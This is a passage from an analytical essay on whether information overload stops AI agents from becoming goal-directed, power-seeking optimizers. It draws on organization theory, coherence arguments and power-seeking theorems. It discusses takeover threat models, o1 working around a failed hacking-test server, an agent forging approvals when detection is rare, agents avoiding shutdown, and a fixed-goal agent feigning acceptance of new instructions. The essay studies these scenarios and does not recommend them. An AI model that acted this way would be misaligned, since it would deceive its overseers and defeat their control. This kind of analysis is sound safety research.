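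The theory has attracted a lot of research but produced few precise predictions. *The attention-based view* (Brielmaier and Friesl) reviewed 173 articles, found the work complex and incoherent, and tried to organize it around situated attention. *Research frontiers on the attention-based view of the firm* (Joseph et al., 2024) defines a firm's strategy as its pattern of attention, meaning the issues on which it keeps spending time and effort. This definition bears directly on the takeover argument.

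If that's right, a firm can pursue a goal steadily even if everyone in it is distracted. Suppose the food company's managers get a report on late deliveries every Monday, and their bonuses depend on it. They may forget about punctuality by Tuesday, but the next report will bring them back to it. The third step of the takeover argument requires an agent that keeps returning to its objective, and a good system of reminders may ensure that as effectively as a good memory would.

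### How executives spend their weeks

Two studies recorded how chief executives, who face many demands on their attention, spend their time. For *The Nature of Managerial Work* (1973), Henry Mintzberg observed five of them for a week each. Half of their activities lasted less than nine minutes, and only a tenth lasted more than an hour. For *How CEOs Manage Time* (2018), Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria had assistants log the time of 27 heads of large companies for thirteen weeks. These executives spent 36% of their time reacting to events and 43% on activities that advanced their own agendas.

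People whose days are broken up by interruptions can still pursue consistent aims. John Kotter, who studied fifteen general managers for a 1982 book, argued that their short and apparently aimless conversations were an efficient way to get things done. A manager who has had the same plan for months can advance it a little with whoever is in the corridor. Someone who timed the conversations would see constant interruption and might miss the plan.

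Larger studies have examined whether the way executives divide their attention affects their firms. Bandiera, Prat and colleagues (2020), in *CEO behavior and firm performance*, collected diaries of everything 1,114 chief executives in six countries did in a working week. An algorithm sorted the executives into two types. "Leaders" spent more time in meetings with several senior people from different parts of the firm, and "managers" spent more time one-on-one with people in core functions such as production. Firms that hired leaders performed better, but only after about three years. Part of this performance gap may exist because some firms had the wrong type for their needs. In an earlier draft, Bandiera and colleagues estimated that 17% of the executives were mismatched.

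The amount of attention also seems to matter. *What do Indian CEOs do?* reports that executives from the families that own their firms worked 9% fewer hours than hired professionals, which accounted for about 18% of the performance gap between the two kinds of firm. None of these studies measured overload, and a one-week diary can't show whether an executive kept to a plan for years. But the three-year delay suggests that performance depends on a pattern of attention that lasts through hundreds of interrupted days.

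### Profit that firms leave uncollected

If limited attention makes firms settle for good enough, outsiders should be able to find profits the firms have missed. Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow, in *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains* (2019), studied sales records from food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains with more than 20,000 stores in total. Shoppers in some neighborhoods are much more sensitive to price than shoppers in others, so a profit-maximizing chain would vary its prices by store. But most chains charged almost the same everywhere. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated that the median chain gave up about $16 million a year as a result.

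The same chains did much better on their overall price level. Differences in average prices between chains were broadly in line with what would maximize profit. So the chains got one large decision about right and neglected thousands of small ones, which is what we would expect if managers gave their limited attention to the decisions that mattered most, and the reverse of what happens in the garbage can model. Some of the neglect may be deliberate. People in the industry mentioned inertia among managers, but also the risk to a chain's image if customers found out that they were paying more than people across town.

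Seaweed farmers in Indonesia provide a clearer case of inattention. They grow their crop by tying small pieces of seaweed to lines in the sea. In *Learning Through Noticing* (2014), Rema Hanna, Sendhil Mullainathan and Joshua Schwartzstein found that most of these farmers, despite plenty of experience, couldn't say how large their pieces were. Trials on the farmers' own plots showed that size had a considerable effect on income. Farmers who took part in the trials and had access to the data didn't change their methods until the researchers gave them a summary that pointed out the connection between size and income.

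The farmers had already wanted a higher income, and one good summary was enough for them to take an opportunity they had missed for years. Gavetti (2012), in *Toward a Behavioral Theory of Strategy*, builds a general theory of business success on cases like this. In his theory, mental limits keep most firms from competing for the best opportunities, which leaves those opportunities open to any firm that can overcome the limits. Similarly, an AI agent that has never tried to get a bigger budget may not have noticed that it could, so it would be risky to conclude that it has no use for one.

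### What interruptions do to people

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of an interruption, which studies of firms can't. In *The Influence of Task Interruption on Individual Decision Making*, Speier, Valacich and Vessey (1999) gave 238 students production-management problems on a computer, with cash prizes of up to $10 for speed and accuracy. In the simple problems, students looked up numbers or spotted trends in a schedule of machine work. In the complex ones, they chose warehouse sites based on several kinds of cost, or planned a paint factory's output and staffing. From time to time, a request for information from the student's manager filled the screen.

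Interruptions sped up work on the simple problems. Students with four interruptions per task finished in 91 seconds, not counting the interruptions themselves, compared with 110 seconds for students with none. The two groups were about equally accurate. The usual explanation is that an interruption raises stress, which narrows attention. A simple problem contains only a few relevant facts, so narrower attention mostly shuts out irrelevant ones.

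On the complex problems, the narrower focus made students miss relevant facts. Interrupted students took 761 seconds, compared with 608 for uninterrupted students, and gave worse answers. In a second experiment, students interrupted twelve times took 1,703 seconds, about twice as long as those interrupted four times, and were also less accurate.

Speier and colleagues had suggested that severe interruption might push people to take shortcuts or settle for a satisfactory answer. This is hard to see in the main task results. Students who took the first acceptable answer should have finished sooner, but these students took twice as long, although much of the extra time probably went on finding their place again. The shortcuts appeared in how students handled the interruptions. Those who got twelve requests from the "manager" spent 21 seconds on each, compared with 38 seconds for those who got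 four, and answered them less accurately.

The students stuck with the main task and gave little attention to the messages that kept interrupting them. For the inbox agent, the main task is dealing with the broken-down truck, and the finance manager's new rule is one of 140 messages. An agent that behaved like these students would keep working on the deliveries and only glance at the rule.

Even very short interruptions can make people lose their place in a task. *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, 2014) describes an experiment in which students repeated a fixed sequence of steps. There were 300 students, according to HealthDay's *Even Brief Interruptions Dramatically Increase Errors*. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds, about as long as one step takes, doubled the rate at which students did the wrong step next, and interruptions of 4.4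 seconds tripled it. But the students made no more mistakes than usual within a step. An AI agent with the same weakness might make a booking correctly but forget it had already done so, and book a second truck for the same nine orders.

Many experiments on interruption use tasks of this sort, which *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* describes as relatively complex, highly dependent on memory and made up of prescribed steps. The experimenter sets the goal, and the session is short. Such experiments measure well how often people lose their place, but they provide little evidence about whether people give up their own goals after months of interruptions.

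In *Focusing on Desirability* (2008), a set of studies of consumer choices, Wendy Liu interrupted people in the middle of a decision and then let them return to it. Afterwards, they gave more weight to how desirable an option was and less to how feasible it was. Liu's explanation is that people who have already been through the details don't go through them again, and start from what they want to achieve. If AI agents reacted like this, an interruption could make them more focused on the goal and less careful about obstacles, which is almost the opposite of what the overload thesis predicts.

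### Does competition leave only maximizers?

When shown evidence that managers don't maximize returns, economists have long replied that it doesn't matter, because competition removes the firms that get things wrong. Armen Alchian illustrated this in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Thousands of travelers leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has gas stations. None of the travelers knows which, but someone who does can predict that all the remaining traffic will soon be on that road. Milton Friedman took the idea further in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He argued that just as a skilled billiard player makes shots as if working out the geometry, firms that survive in a competitive market act as if they maximized their returns, whatever their managers think they are doing.

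This argument from selection pressure would apply to AI agents too. If it works, it doesn't matter how an overloaded agent searches, because training and the market will keep the agents that behave like maximizers. But Alchian's version supports a weaker conclusion than Friedman's. A firm has to make some profit to survive, but it doesn't have to maximize it. A retail chain that gives up $16 million a year is in no danger if its rivals do the same.

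Sidney Winter examined the argument in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964) and found that it needs several further assumptions. Firms must keep doing what worked. If a firm hits on the best price by luck and picks another at random the next month, its success doesn't preserve the good price. Profitable firms must also grow, because a family firm with excellent methods and no wish to expand will never drive out its rivals. And conditions must stay the same for long enough, because a habit that is profitable when fuel is cheap can ruin a delivery company when fuel is expensive.

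Selection between firms can take a very long time. Suppose a maximizing firm and a satisficing firm start at the same size, and the maximizer grows 6% a year while the satisficer grows 5%. The maximizer will be twice as large after ln 2 / ln(1.06/1.05) ≈ 73 years. If the growth rates were 10% and zero, it would take just over seven years. Competition therefore removes firms that are nearly good enough much more slowly than it removes hopeless ones.

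Winter and Richard Nelson developed an alternative in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), in which a firm's routines play the role of genes. Firms mostly repeat what they did before, look for something better when profits are too low, and grow or shrink depending on how well their routines pay. In one of their simulations, a firm that earned at least 16% on its capital kept its production method, and a firm that earned less looked for a new one, either similar to its own or used by a competitor. Although none of the firms maximized anything, wages and output per worker rose in the simulated economy, much as they did in the United States between 1909 and 1949.

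Nelson and Winter wanted to show that economists could do without the assumption that firms maximize profits. Their simulation also gives a reason to doubt that overload weakens the threat. A population of satisficers can improve steadily for decades, as long as something keeps selecting among them. Training selects much faster than a market, which might need decades to favor one delivery company over another. Winter's other conditions also apply to training, which can strengthen only behavior the model has tried, and that behavior may fail when circumstances change.

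### From a firm to an AI agent

A language model's context window is much like managerial attention. According to Ocasio, only the issues and answers that decision-makers attend to can affect what they do. Likewise, an instruction that has dropped out of an agent's context window can't affect its next action unless something brings it back. In *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) argue that the parallel is good enough for engineers to borrow from the study of organizations, for example when deciding how to divide work among several agents.

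Xian and colleagues also explain how language models differ from employees. The models lack the human experience that organizations take for granted in their staff, and theories of organizational design don't allow for agents that have trouble staying in their assigned roles over a long exchange. A finance manager doesn't lose track of the role after forty phone calls. Staff also remind one another of the rules. If the operations manager forgets the rule about outside carriers, the finance manager will remember it and complain. An agent that runs the inbox alone has no such reminders unless its developers supply notes, automatic checks or more copies of the agent.

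Cyert and March had the impression that most managers spend much more time and energy managing their own coalition than dealing with the outside world. A single agent with a single objective has no coalition to manage, so it might direct more of its limited attention outward than an equally able company could.

Companies can have large effects on the world around them despite their internal conflicts and rough rules. Panle Jia estimated in *What Happens When Wal-Mart Comes to Town* (2008) that Wal-Mart's expansion between the late 1980s and the late 1990s accounted for 40 to 50% of the net change in the number of small discount stores in the places Jia studied. To have this effect, a chain needs low costs, a routine for opening new stores, and managers who keep using it, but not the best price for every item in every store. An AI agent could likewise accept the first decent option in each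 of a thousand small decisions and still take business, money or control away from other people, if those decisions all pushed in the same direction.

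## Arguments that capable systems become goal-directed optimizers

There are two main arguments for why an AI agent's many small decisions would all serve the same goal. The coherence argument is that conflicting preferences waste resources, so a capable agent will get rid of the conflicts and end up behaving like a maximizer. The selection argument is that long tasks are full of obstacles, so training for success favors agents that keep finding ways around them. Overload might weaken the pressure to resolve conflicting preferences while strengthening the selection for agents that get around obstacles.

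### A money pump

Suppose the inbox agent prefers carrier A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will always pay €5 to switch to a carrier it prefers. It starts with a booking with C. A broker offers it B for €5, then A for another €5, then C for another €5. The agent accepts each offer and ends up with its original booking, €15 poorer. Its preferences haven't changed, so the broker can repeat the offers until the agent has spent its entire €2,000 allowance on 400 switches.

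Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this kind of argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, starting with an example about pizza. A person can prefer pineapple to onions without making a mistake, but circular preferences are a problem whatever the toppings are.

An agent that knew about all three offers could protect itself by refusing the second switch, because it would see where that led. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* therefore uses a stricter test: the agent has to pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face. Another set of offers passes this test. The agent now has a booking with A, and the broker will make these offers in order until it accepts one:

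1. Pay €5 to keep A and end the negotiation.
2. Swap A for B at no charge.
3. Swap A for C at no charge.

The agent could keep A for free by refusing all three offers. But it knows it would accept the third, because it prefers C to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave it with C, and it prefers B to C, so it would accept the second. That means refusing the first offer would leave it with B. It prefers A to B, so it pays the €5.

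Circular preferences violate only one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. If similar money pumps worked against every violation, an agent that nobody could exploit would have to maximize expected utility. The coherence argument adds that a sufficiently capable agent won't let itself be exploited.

### Any behavior fits some utility function

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that this conclusion is nearly empty. Suppose the inbox agent breaks down and answers every message with "noted". We can write a utility function that gives it 1 point for each such answer and 0 for anything else. The broken agent always gets the highest possible score, so it counts as a perfect maximizer, and the broker can't get any money out of it.

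Any agent maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the agent would in fact do, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 to anything else. Even a robot that twitches on the floor maximizes such a function. So knowing that an agent maximizes some utility function isn't enough to predict whether it will gather money or resist correction.

By the same recipe, the agent that went in a circle may not have made a mistake, since it might have wanted exactly that series of bookings. People who pay to fly to Paris and back also end up where they started with less money, but we don't conclude that the airline tricked them.

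Defenders of the coherence argument answer that such utility functions are very unlikely in practice. If training grades an agent on its deliveries, an agent that spends its allowance going in circles will score badly and training will change it. This answer is reasonable, but it relies on a fact about training that is not part of the theorem, so someone has to show separately that the agent cares about outcomes.

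### Agents that cannot compare everything

The ordering condition requires an agent to be able to compare any two prospects. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) argues that nothing forces a capable agent to meet this condition. According to Thornley, no theorem proves that an agent must be representable as an expected-utility maximizer or else risk choosing a strategy that is worse than another available strategy. People in AI safety had cited theorems as proof of this claim for about fifteen years.

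Suppose carrier A is faster, carrier B has better refrigeration, and the inbox agent has no preference between them, even after A raises its price by €50. This differs from valuing them equally, because an agent that had valued them equally would prefer B after the increase.

This seems to invite a new money pump. The agent swaps A for B, since it does not prefer A to B, and then swaps B for A at the higher price, losing €50. In Thornley's simple defense, the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. It turned down A at the old price, so it will refuse A at the new one. This rule never makes the agent act against a preference, because it had no preference between B and the more expensive A. Nobody can exploit the agent, even though no single utility function represents its preferences.

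Philosophers disagree about whether this is enough. Doody maintains in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* that incomplete preferences already make an agent vulnerable to money pumps. The dispute may be about whether the preferences alone must protect the agent or it can also rely on a rule about its past choices.

An agent can follow a rule about its past choices only if it remembers them, and overload can damage that memory. If compaction removes the record that the agent once had A at the old price, the agent will accept A at the new one. Its developers could fix this by training it to put a consistent value on every carrier, which would make it more like a maximizer, but they could also fix it without that effect by keeping better records.

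The gaps could be useful for safety. In later work, Thornley proposed training agents to have no preference about how soon people shut them down, so that they would have no reason to give anything up to delay shutdown.

### A force toward consistency

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that coherence is logically compatible with any behavior. But the important question is which behavior is likely, and Grace thinks the argument still has some force on that question.

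In one of Grace's examples, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then saves $1 by agreeing that the user will go only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership offered. We could invent a utility function that favors exactly this sequence. But if the assistant is actually driven by wishes for a membership, a better membership and savings, and weighs them differently each time, then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

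Grace describes three ways this reason could have an effect. The agent could correct itself, its makers or its training could correct it, or more consistent agents could outcompete it. An agent that has removed such conflicts will usually want roughly what it wanted before but waste less in pursuing it, so it tends to push harder in one direction. Grace compares an agent that still has these conflicts to a company that goes through three chief executives with different views of everything. Even if none of them sabotages the others, each undoes some of the previous one's work.

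The strength of this force is unknown. Grace points out that humans have not become coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, and that the argument may not apply to a system with nothing like preferences inside it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise concludes that there is some pressure toward coherence, but that coherence is not logically necessary.

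Overload makes an agent correct itself less, because it needs spare attention to notice that it has been weighing price and speed inconsistently. Training and competition don't depend on the agent's attention. Heavy overload could even make them stronger, because an agent that wastes money has less to spend on a replacement truck.

### Obstacles select for persistence

The selection argument extends Soares's claim that an AI can succeed at long tasks only if it brings about the result despite obstacles. It doesn't depend on a theorem about preferences.

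Suppose each step of a task has a 5% chance of running into an obstacle. An agent that gives up at the first obstacle finishes 77% of five-step tasks but only about 0.6% of hundred-step tasks (0.95¹⁰⁰). A persistent agent that overcomes nine in ten obstacles finishes 98% of the short tasks and 61% of the long ones. Training therefore favors persistence much more strongly on long tasks, where it multiplies the success rate by about a hundred, than on short tasks, where it helps only slightly. This matters because the tasks that agents can finish have been getting longer.

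Yudkowsky and Soares make the argument for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). One of their examples is a hacking test that OpenAI gave its o1 model in 2024. The model was supposed to break into a server and retrieve a secret, but the server had failed to start. o1 searched the network, found a badly configured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the server with a command to print the secret. Yudkowsky and Soares think that training on many hard problems strengthens general habits like trying another way, because they help with almost all of those problems.

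*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticizes the book mainly for making claims that can't be falsified. At least the selection argument can be tested, because it predicts that agents trained on longer tasks will try harder when something blocks their way.

It's much less clear what such an agent will regard as an obstacle. On Monday, the broken truck and the finance manager's rule both stand in the way of the inbox agent's deliveries. If its reward in training depended only on deliveries, training would have reinforced ways around both. Developers can penalize forged approvals only if they catch them. Suppose an on-time order earns 1 point, but an agent that uses forgery to get it loses 10 points instead if the developers find out. When the order would otherwise be late and earn nothing, forgery still raises the agent's average score if developers detect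 fewer than one case in eleven. With better detection, the same training could produce an agent that finds ways around a broken truck but follows the finance manager's rule.

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target states from anywhere within a much larger set of starting states, even if something disturbs it along the way. A ball in a bowl meets this definition, since it rolls to the bottom from any point on the side and returns if someone nudges it. For the inbox agent, the target states are those in which every order arrives on time, and the starting states are all the situations on a Monday from which it can still achieve that. An agent that always takes the first acceptable carrier can therefore be a strong optimizer in Flint's sense, as long as it looks for another carrier when the first one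 cancels.

### Following a plan and correcting errors

A simple calculation shows how much correction helps. Suppose a vehicle has to move along a straight line for 100 steps, and at each step a random error with a typical size of 1 pushes it left or right. If the vehicle follows a fixed plan and never checks its position, its errors partly cancel out, but their variances add up to 100, so it typically ends √100 = 10 away from the line.

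A controller measures its distance from the line before each step and steers to cancel it. Only the error from the final step remains, so the controller typically ends 1 away from the line. After 10,000 steps, the fixed plan would be about 100 away, while the controller would still be about 1 away.

Overloaded agents don't correct everything at once, so it's useful to weaken the controller. If it cancels only a fraction k of its distance x at each step, then

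new x = (1 − k) × x + new error

and the typical distance settles at 1/√(k(2 − k)). A controller can also look less often, or have a sensor that makes mistakes.

| Behavior | Typical distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Follows a fixed plan | 10 |
| Cancels the whole distance at every step | 1 |
| Cancels a tenth of the distance at every step | 2.3 |
| Cancels the whole distance, but only every tenth step | 3.2 |
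| Cancels the whole distance, using a sensor with errors of size 3 | 3.2 |
| Cancels 28% of the distance, using the same sensor | 1.9 |

Even the weakest controllers in the table remove about two-thirds of the error. An agent that returned to its objective only between long interruptions could therefore still get close to it, so the steady pursuit in the takeover argument doesn't require constant attention. With a bad sensor, however, the controller that reacts to every reading does worse than one that responds less.

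Noise also greatly increases the selection pressure in favor of the full controller over the fixed plan, even though it makes both perform worse. Suppose training rewards any vehicle that ends within 2 of the line. When the error at each step is 0.1, the fixed plan succeeds 95% of the time and the controller almost always, so training only slightly favors the controller. When the error is 1, the fixed plan succeeds 16% of the time and the controller 95%.

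This effect has a limit. With errors of size 100, the controller succeeds 1.6% of the time and the fixed plan 0.2%. The controller is still far better, but successes would be so rare that training might progress very slowly. Overload probably selects most strongly for persistent agents when it is severe enough to defeat rigid plans but mild enough that persistence usually works.

### What a robust agent must know

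The controller contains almost no information about the world, and the good regulator theorem does not rule this out. People often take the theorem to mean that any good controller of a system must contain a model of it, but *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) points out that the theorem shows much less, and that the "model" in it can be trivial. The paper also proves a stronger result about agents that cope with changed conditions.

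Richens and Everitt consider an agent that has to make nearly the best possible decision after any of a large set of changes to its environment. The agent is told what has changed but can't practice under the new conditions. They compare it to a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have already received some treatment. To keep making good decisions, the doctor has to know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another. They prove that any agent this adaptable must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, and that the model becomes exact as the agent's decisions become optimal.

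The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. As a simplified example, suppose the inbox agent can send its own truck over a bridge, which is worth 100 if the bridge is open and nothing if it is closed. An outside carrier that uses another road is always worth 60. We tell the agent that there is a chance q that the council will close the bridge, and that otherwise the day is normal. We then raise q until the agent switches to the outside carrier. If it switches at q = 0.25 and is choosing well, then the two options must be equally good at that point. With p as the chance that the bridge is open on a normal day,

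(1 − 0.25) × p × 100 = 60

so p = 0.8. We have learned how often the bridge is open without asking the agent for a forecast.

Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, which rules out most of what an AI agent does. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose actions do affect the environment. Such an agent can be given a goal made up of up to n smaller goals in sequence, and it achieves that goal at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would.

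The method is again to offer the agent a choice. It can press a red button and then try to reach a future in which a carrier is late on at most k of its next 100 trips, or press a green button and try to reach one in which the carrier is late more often than that. If it presses green for every k below 20 and red from 20 upward, it is behaving as if the carrier is late about 20% of the time. If P is the true chance that an action leads to a given result, the error of the recovered estimate is at most

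√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P at 20% and δ at 0.1, the estimate is within 6 percentage points of the truth for goals of 101 parts, and within 2 points for goals of 1,001 parts. So an agent that succeeds at longer tasks must know more about its world. The bound is loose for rare events. If P is 1%, an agent that handles goals of 101 parts could be wrong by 1.5 points, which is more than the probability itself. So it could be excellent at deliveries and still know very little about what would happen if it forged an approval.

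The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states, where the agent can see everything, can get from any state to any other, and faces rules that never change. It also assumes the agent never acts at random. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that randomize, provided δ is below one half. A capable agent therefore still has to learn how its world works, even with noise and limited information.

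They might stop it from becoming capable, though. Richens and colleagues note that where nobody can learn a good model, no agent is guaranteed to succeed at long tasks. They also prove that an agent aiming only at the immediate result of its next action needn't learn a model.

These theorems support the first step of the takeover argument, in which people build an agent that understands its world well enough to plan. They provide much less support for the claim that the agent will steadily pursue a goal. The agents in the 2025 theorem take on whatever goal someone gives them, which is almost the opposite of having a fixed goal of their own. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the term "world model" as surprisingly ambiguous, and adds that even a rule for choosing actions can count as implicitly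 containing one. An overloaded inbox agent might contain all the information needed to plan against the finance manager and still only rebook trucks.

### Fixed goals, endless goals and wide scope

The thermostat in the company's cold store is a persistent controller. It cools the room to four degrees from any starting temperature and does so again whenever someone leaves the door open. But if the staff change the setting to two degrees, it cools the room to two degrees just as persistently. It stops when the room reaches the set temperature. It acts only through the compressor, so it has no way to improve its electricity supply.

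A takeover needs an agent that differs from the thermostat in all of these respects, and an agent can be persistent without differing in any of them. The inbox agent could work around every problem on Monday, stop when the last order arrives, and accept a different objective on Tuesday. AlphaGo Zero searches very effectively for winning moves, but only on the Go board. Scope is the least reassuring of these limits for an agent with a mail account and a payment system, because it can already write to anyone and buy things.

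*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* argues that people could build a dangerous optimizer out of a model that has no goals. In its fictional example, a user asks a language model for a better way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow. The model has no desire for paperclips, but it answers the question with a short program that prompts the same model for ideas and for code to carry out each one, then runs the code. The user reads the program and decides not to run it. If run, it would keep trying ideas, and some of its copies might improve the program itself. Companies now routinely run software that calls a model repeatedly, so evidence that the model has no lasting goals of its own doesn't settle how the whole system will behave.

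A separate dispute is whether capable systems will have fixed goals. In *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* (2022), the blogger nostalgebraist used the term "wrapper-mind" for a mind with a fixed goal outside its intelligent parts, which all serve the goal and can't revise it. Many risk arguments assume this structure. But people reconsider what they want as they learn more, and it isn't clear why an intelligent machine would have to be built differently.

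Commercial pressure may also work against fixed goals. Suppose the food company starts to care more about costs than punctuality. An agent with a fixed goal of punctuality has a reason to resist the change, while an agent that adopts whatever objective it is given starts cutting costs without spending effort on protecting its old goal. If the company can see the difference, it will keep the adaptable agent.

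Defenders of the fixed-goal picture have two replies. First, the goal could be as complicated as a person's idea of a good life, rather than as simple as punctuality, and an agent that pursued it hard enough would still damage whatever the goal left out. Second, the company may not see the difference, because an agent with a fixed goal could accept the new instructions in order to stay in use. The second reply assumes an agent that plans far ahead and keeps its goal through many changes of task. Training that rewards getting around obstacles within a task doesn't obviously produce such an agent.

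### Does uncertainty make an agent cautious?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned that a system that optimizes only some of the things people care about will often push the others to extremes. The inbox agent, for example, might run its drivers to exhaustion if its objective left them out. *AGI is likely to be cautious* replies that extreme actions make sense only for an agent that knows its environment perfectly. A capable agent would realize how much it doesn't know, so it would gather information first and prefer actions it can undo.

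The inbox agent faces a small version of this choice when it considers sending a chilled load with an unfamiliar carrier. The delivery is worth 100 if the truck's refrigeration works. If it doesn't, the load spoils and the loss is 200. The agent puts the chance of working refrigeration at 70%, so sending the load at once is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10 on average. Checking first avoids the loss, so its expected value is 70 minus the cost of checking. If checking costs 5, that leaves 65, so a maximizer will check.

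But the same maximizer will skip the check if it costs more than 60, as it might on a very busy Monday, when overload raises the cost of checking. So overload can reduce the caution that uncertainty produces in a capable agent.

Readers of the post made a different objection, that an agent could be cautious about the universe without being cautious toward people. An agent seeking more information before it acted might take over much of the Earth's resources to build a better telescope, and prevent anyone from switching it off in the meantime. Others thought that a more reckless system would defeat a cautious one. The post concedes that caution probably wouldn't make human survival more likely. A cautious agent avoids losses it can't reverse, and under its objective, being switched off could be one of them.

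## Whether agents that settle for enough still seek power

Being switched off is a loss under almost any objective, because an agent that is off can't deliver food, write software or do anything else. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that many different agents would therefore want some of the same things. Nick Bostrom gave this idea, called instrumental convergence, its standard form in 2012. He argued that certain means raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The usual examples include survival, resources, information, better thinking and protection of the agent's current goals.

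This reasoning seems to fit maximizers best. If the inbox agent wants as many punctual deliveries as possible, it can always use more money. If it only needs 95% of deliveries to be on time and already achieves that, it has no obvious use for more money. For an overloaded agent that settles for enough, the takeover argument would then fail at its fourth step, where the agent seeks power.

### Why more options usually win

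*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave the first formal theory of this tendency. It models the environment as a Markov decision process with a finite number of states, each of which has a reward. The agent's actions move it between states with fixed probabilities. The agent always knows which state it is in and chooses the actions that earn the most reward.

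In their sense, a state has power if an agent there could achieve many different goals. To measure this, we draw the rewards at random many times, work out how well the best possible plan would do each time, and average the results. Suppose each reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a single state gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose between two states and stay there gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3, so it has more power.

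The theorem is about which actions are best for most goals. In one example from the video game Pac-Man, the player can go left and die, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death is best in two of them and survival in four. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if the outcomes on one side include a copy of those on the other, then at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favor the larger side as favor the smaller. Models usually represent shutdown as one state that leads nowhere else, so agents that maximize average reward over the long run tend to avoid it.

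The tendency to seek power depends on looking ahead. If rewards are random, an agent that cares only about the reward in the next state is equally likely to choose either move, since it ignores what each move makes possible later.

### Satisficers, minimizers and random choices

A later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), drops the assumption that the agent maximizes. It requires only that the agent is "retargetable", which roughly means that changing its goal can redirect it from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. Suppose each goal that leads the agent to the smaller set has n rearrangements that lead it to the larger set, and no two of these goals share a rearrangement. Then at least n times as many goals lead to the larger set. Maximizers can meet this condition, but so can agents that pick at random among all acceptable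 outcomes and agents that always pick the worst outcome.

Suppose the inbox agent can either let the staff switch it off until Tuesday, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose any of four others. We give each of the five outcomes a random value between 0 and 1. Each is equally likely to be the best, so a maximizer stays on four times in five.

Now suppose a satisficer accepts any outcome worth at least 0.5 and picks one of those at random. All outcomes are equally likely to be acceptable, and all acceptable outcomes are equally likely to be picked. The satisficer therefore also stays on four times in five, whatever the threshold, provided that at least one outcome is acceptable.

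Simon's satisficer instead takes the first acceptable outcome it finds, so the order in which it considers outcomes matters. The threshold in the table is still 0.5.

| How the agent decides | Chance that it stays on |
|---|---|
| Picks the best of the five outcomes | 80% |
| Picks the worst of the five outcomes | 80% |
| Picks at random among the acceptable outcomes | 80% |
| Takes the first acceptable outcome, considering shutdown first | 47% |
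| Takes the first acceptable outcome, considering shutdown last | 94% |
| Compares only the immediate reward of each move | 50% |

If the threshold were 0.1, the satisficer that considers shutdown first would stay on only 10% of the time. Whether the agent maximizes or satisfices matters less here than which option it considers first and how far ahead it looks. Overload can change both. A busy agent relies more on its defaults. It will usually accept shutdown if it was trained to think first of following the staff's requests, and usually avoid it if it thinks first of ways around interruptions. If it is too busy to plan beyond its next move, its incentive to stay on disappears.

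Turner and Tadepalli are likewise less worried when changing an agent's goal redirects only its immediate actions, not the final outcomes it brings about. But they add that such an agent is less useful, so companies have a reason to prefer agents that look ahead.

The result for agents that choose at random also shows that an agent can "seek" power in these theorems without wanting it. An agent that picks one of the five outcomes at random has no wish to stay on, but four of the outcomes require it. The agent must still be able to reach the outcome it picks. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination, which is very different from turning the steering wheel at random. An overloaded agent that keeps losing its place may be closer to the driver who turns the wheel at random.

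Ability matters for the same reason. DQN, an early game-playing AI, never left the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, so no choice of goal could have made it leave. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to produce agents that people can direct toward many more outcomes and that therefore tend more strongly to seek power.

### Thorstad's objections

The takeover argument requires that agents would pursue power so strongly that humanity permanently lost control. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the theorems show at most that agents would tend to keep their options open or avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but they don't prove it. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that disempowering people might close off some of an agent's options, because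 it could leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

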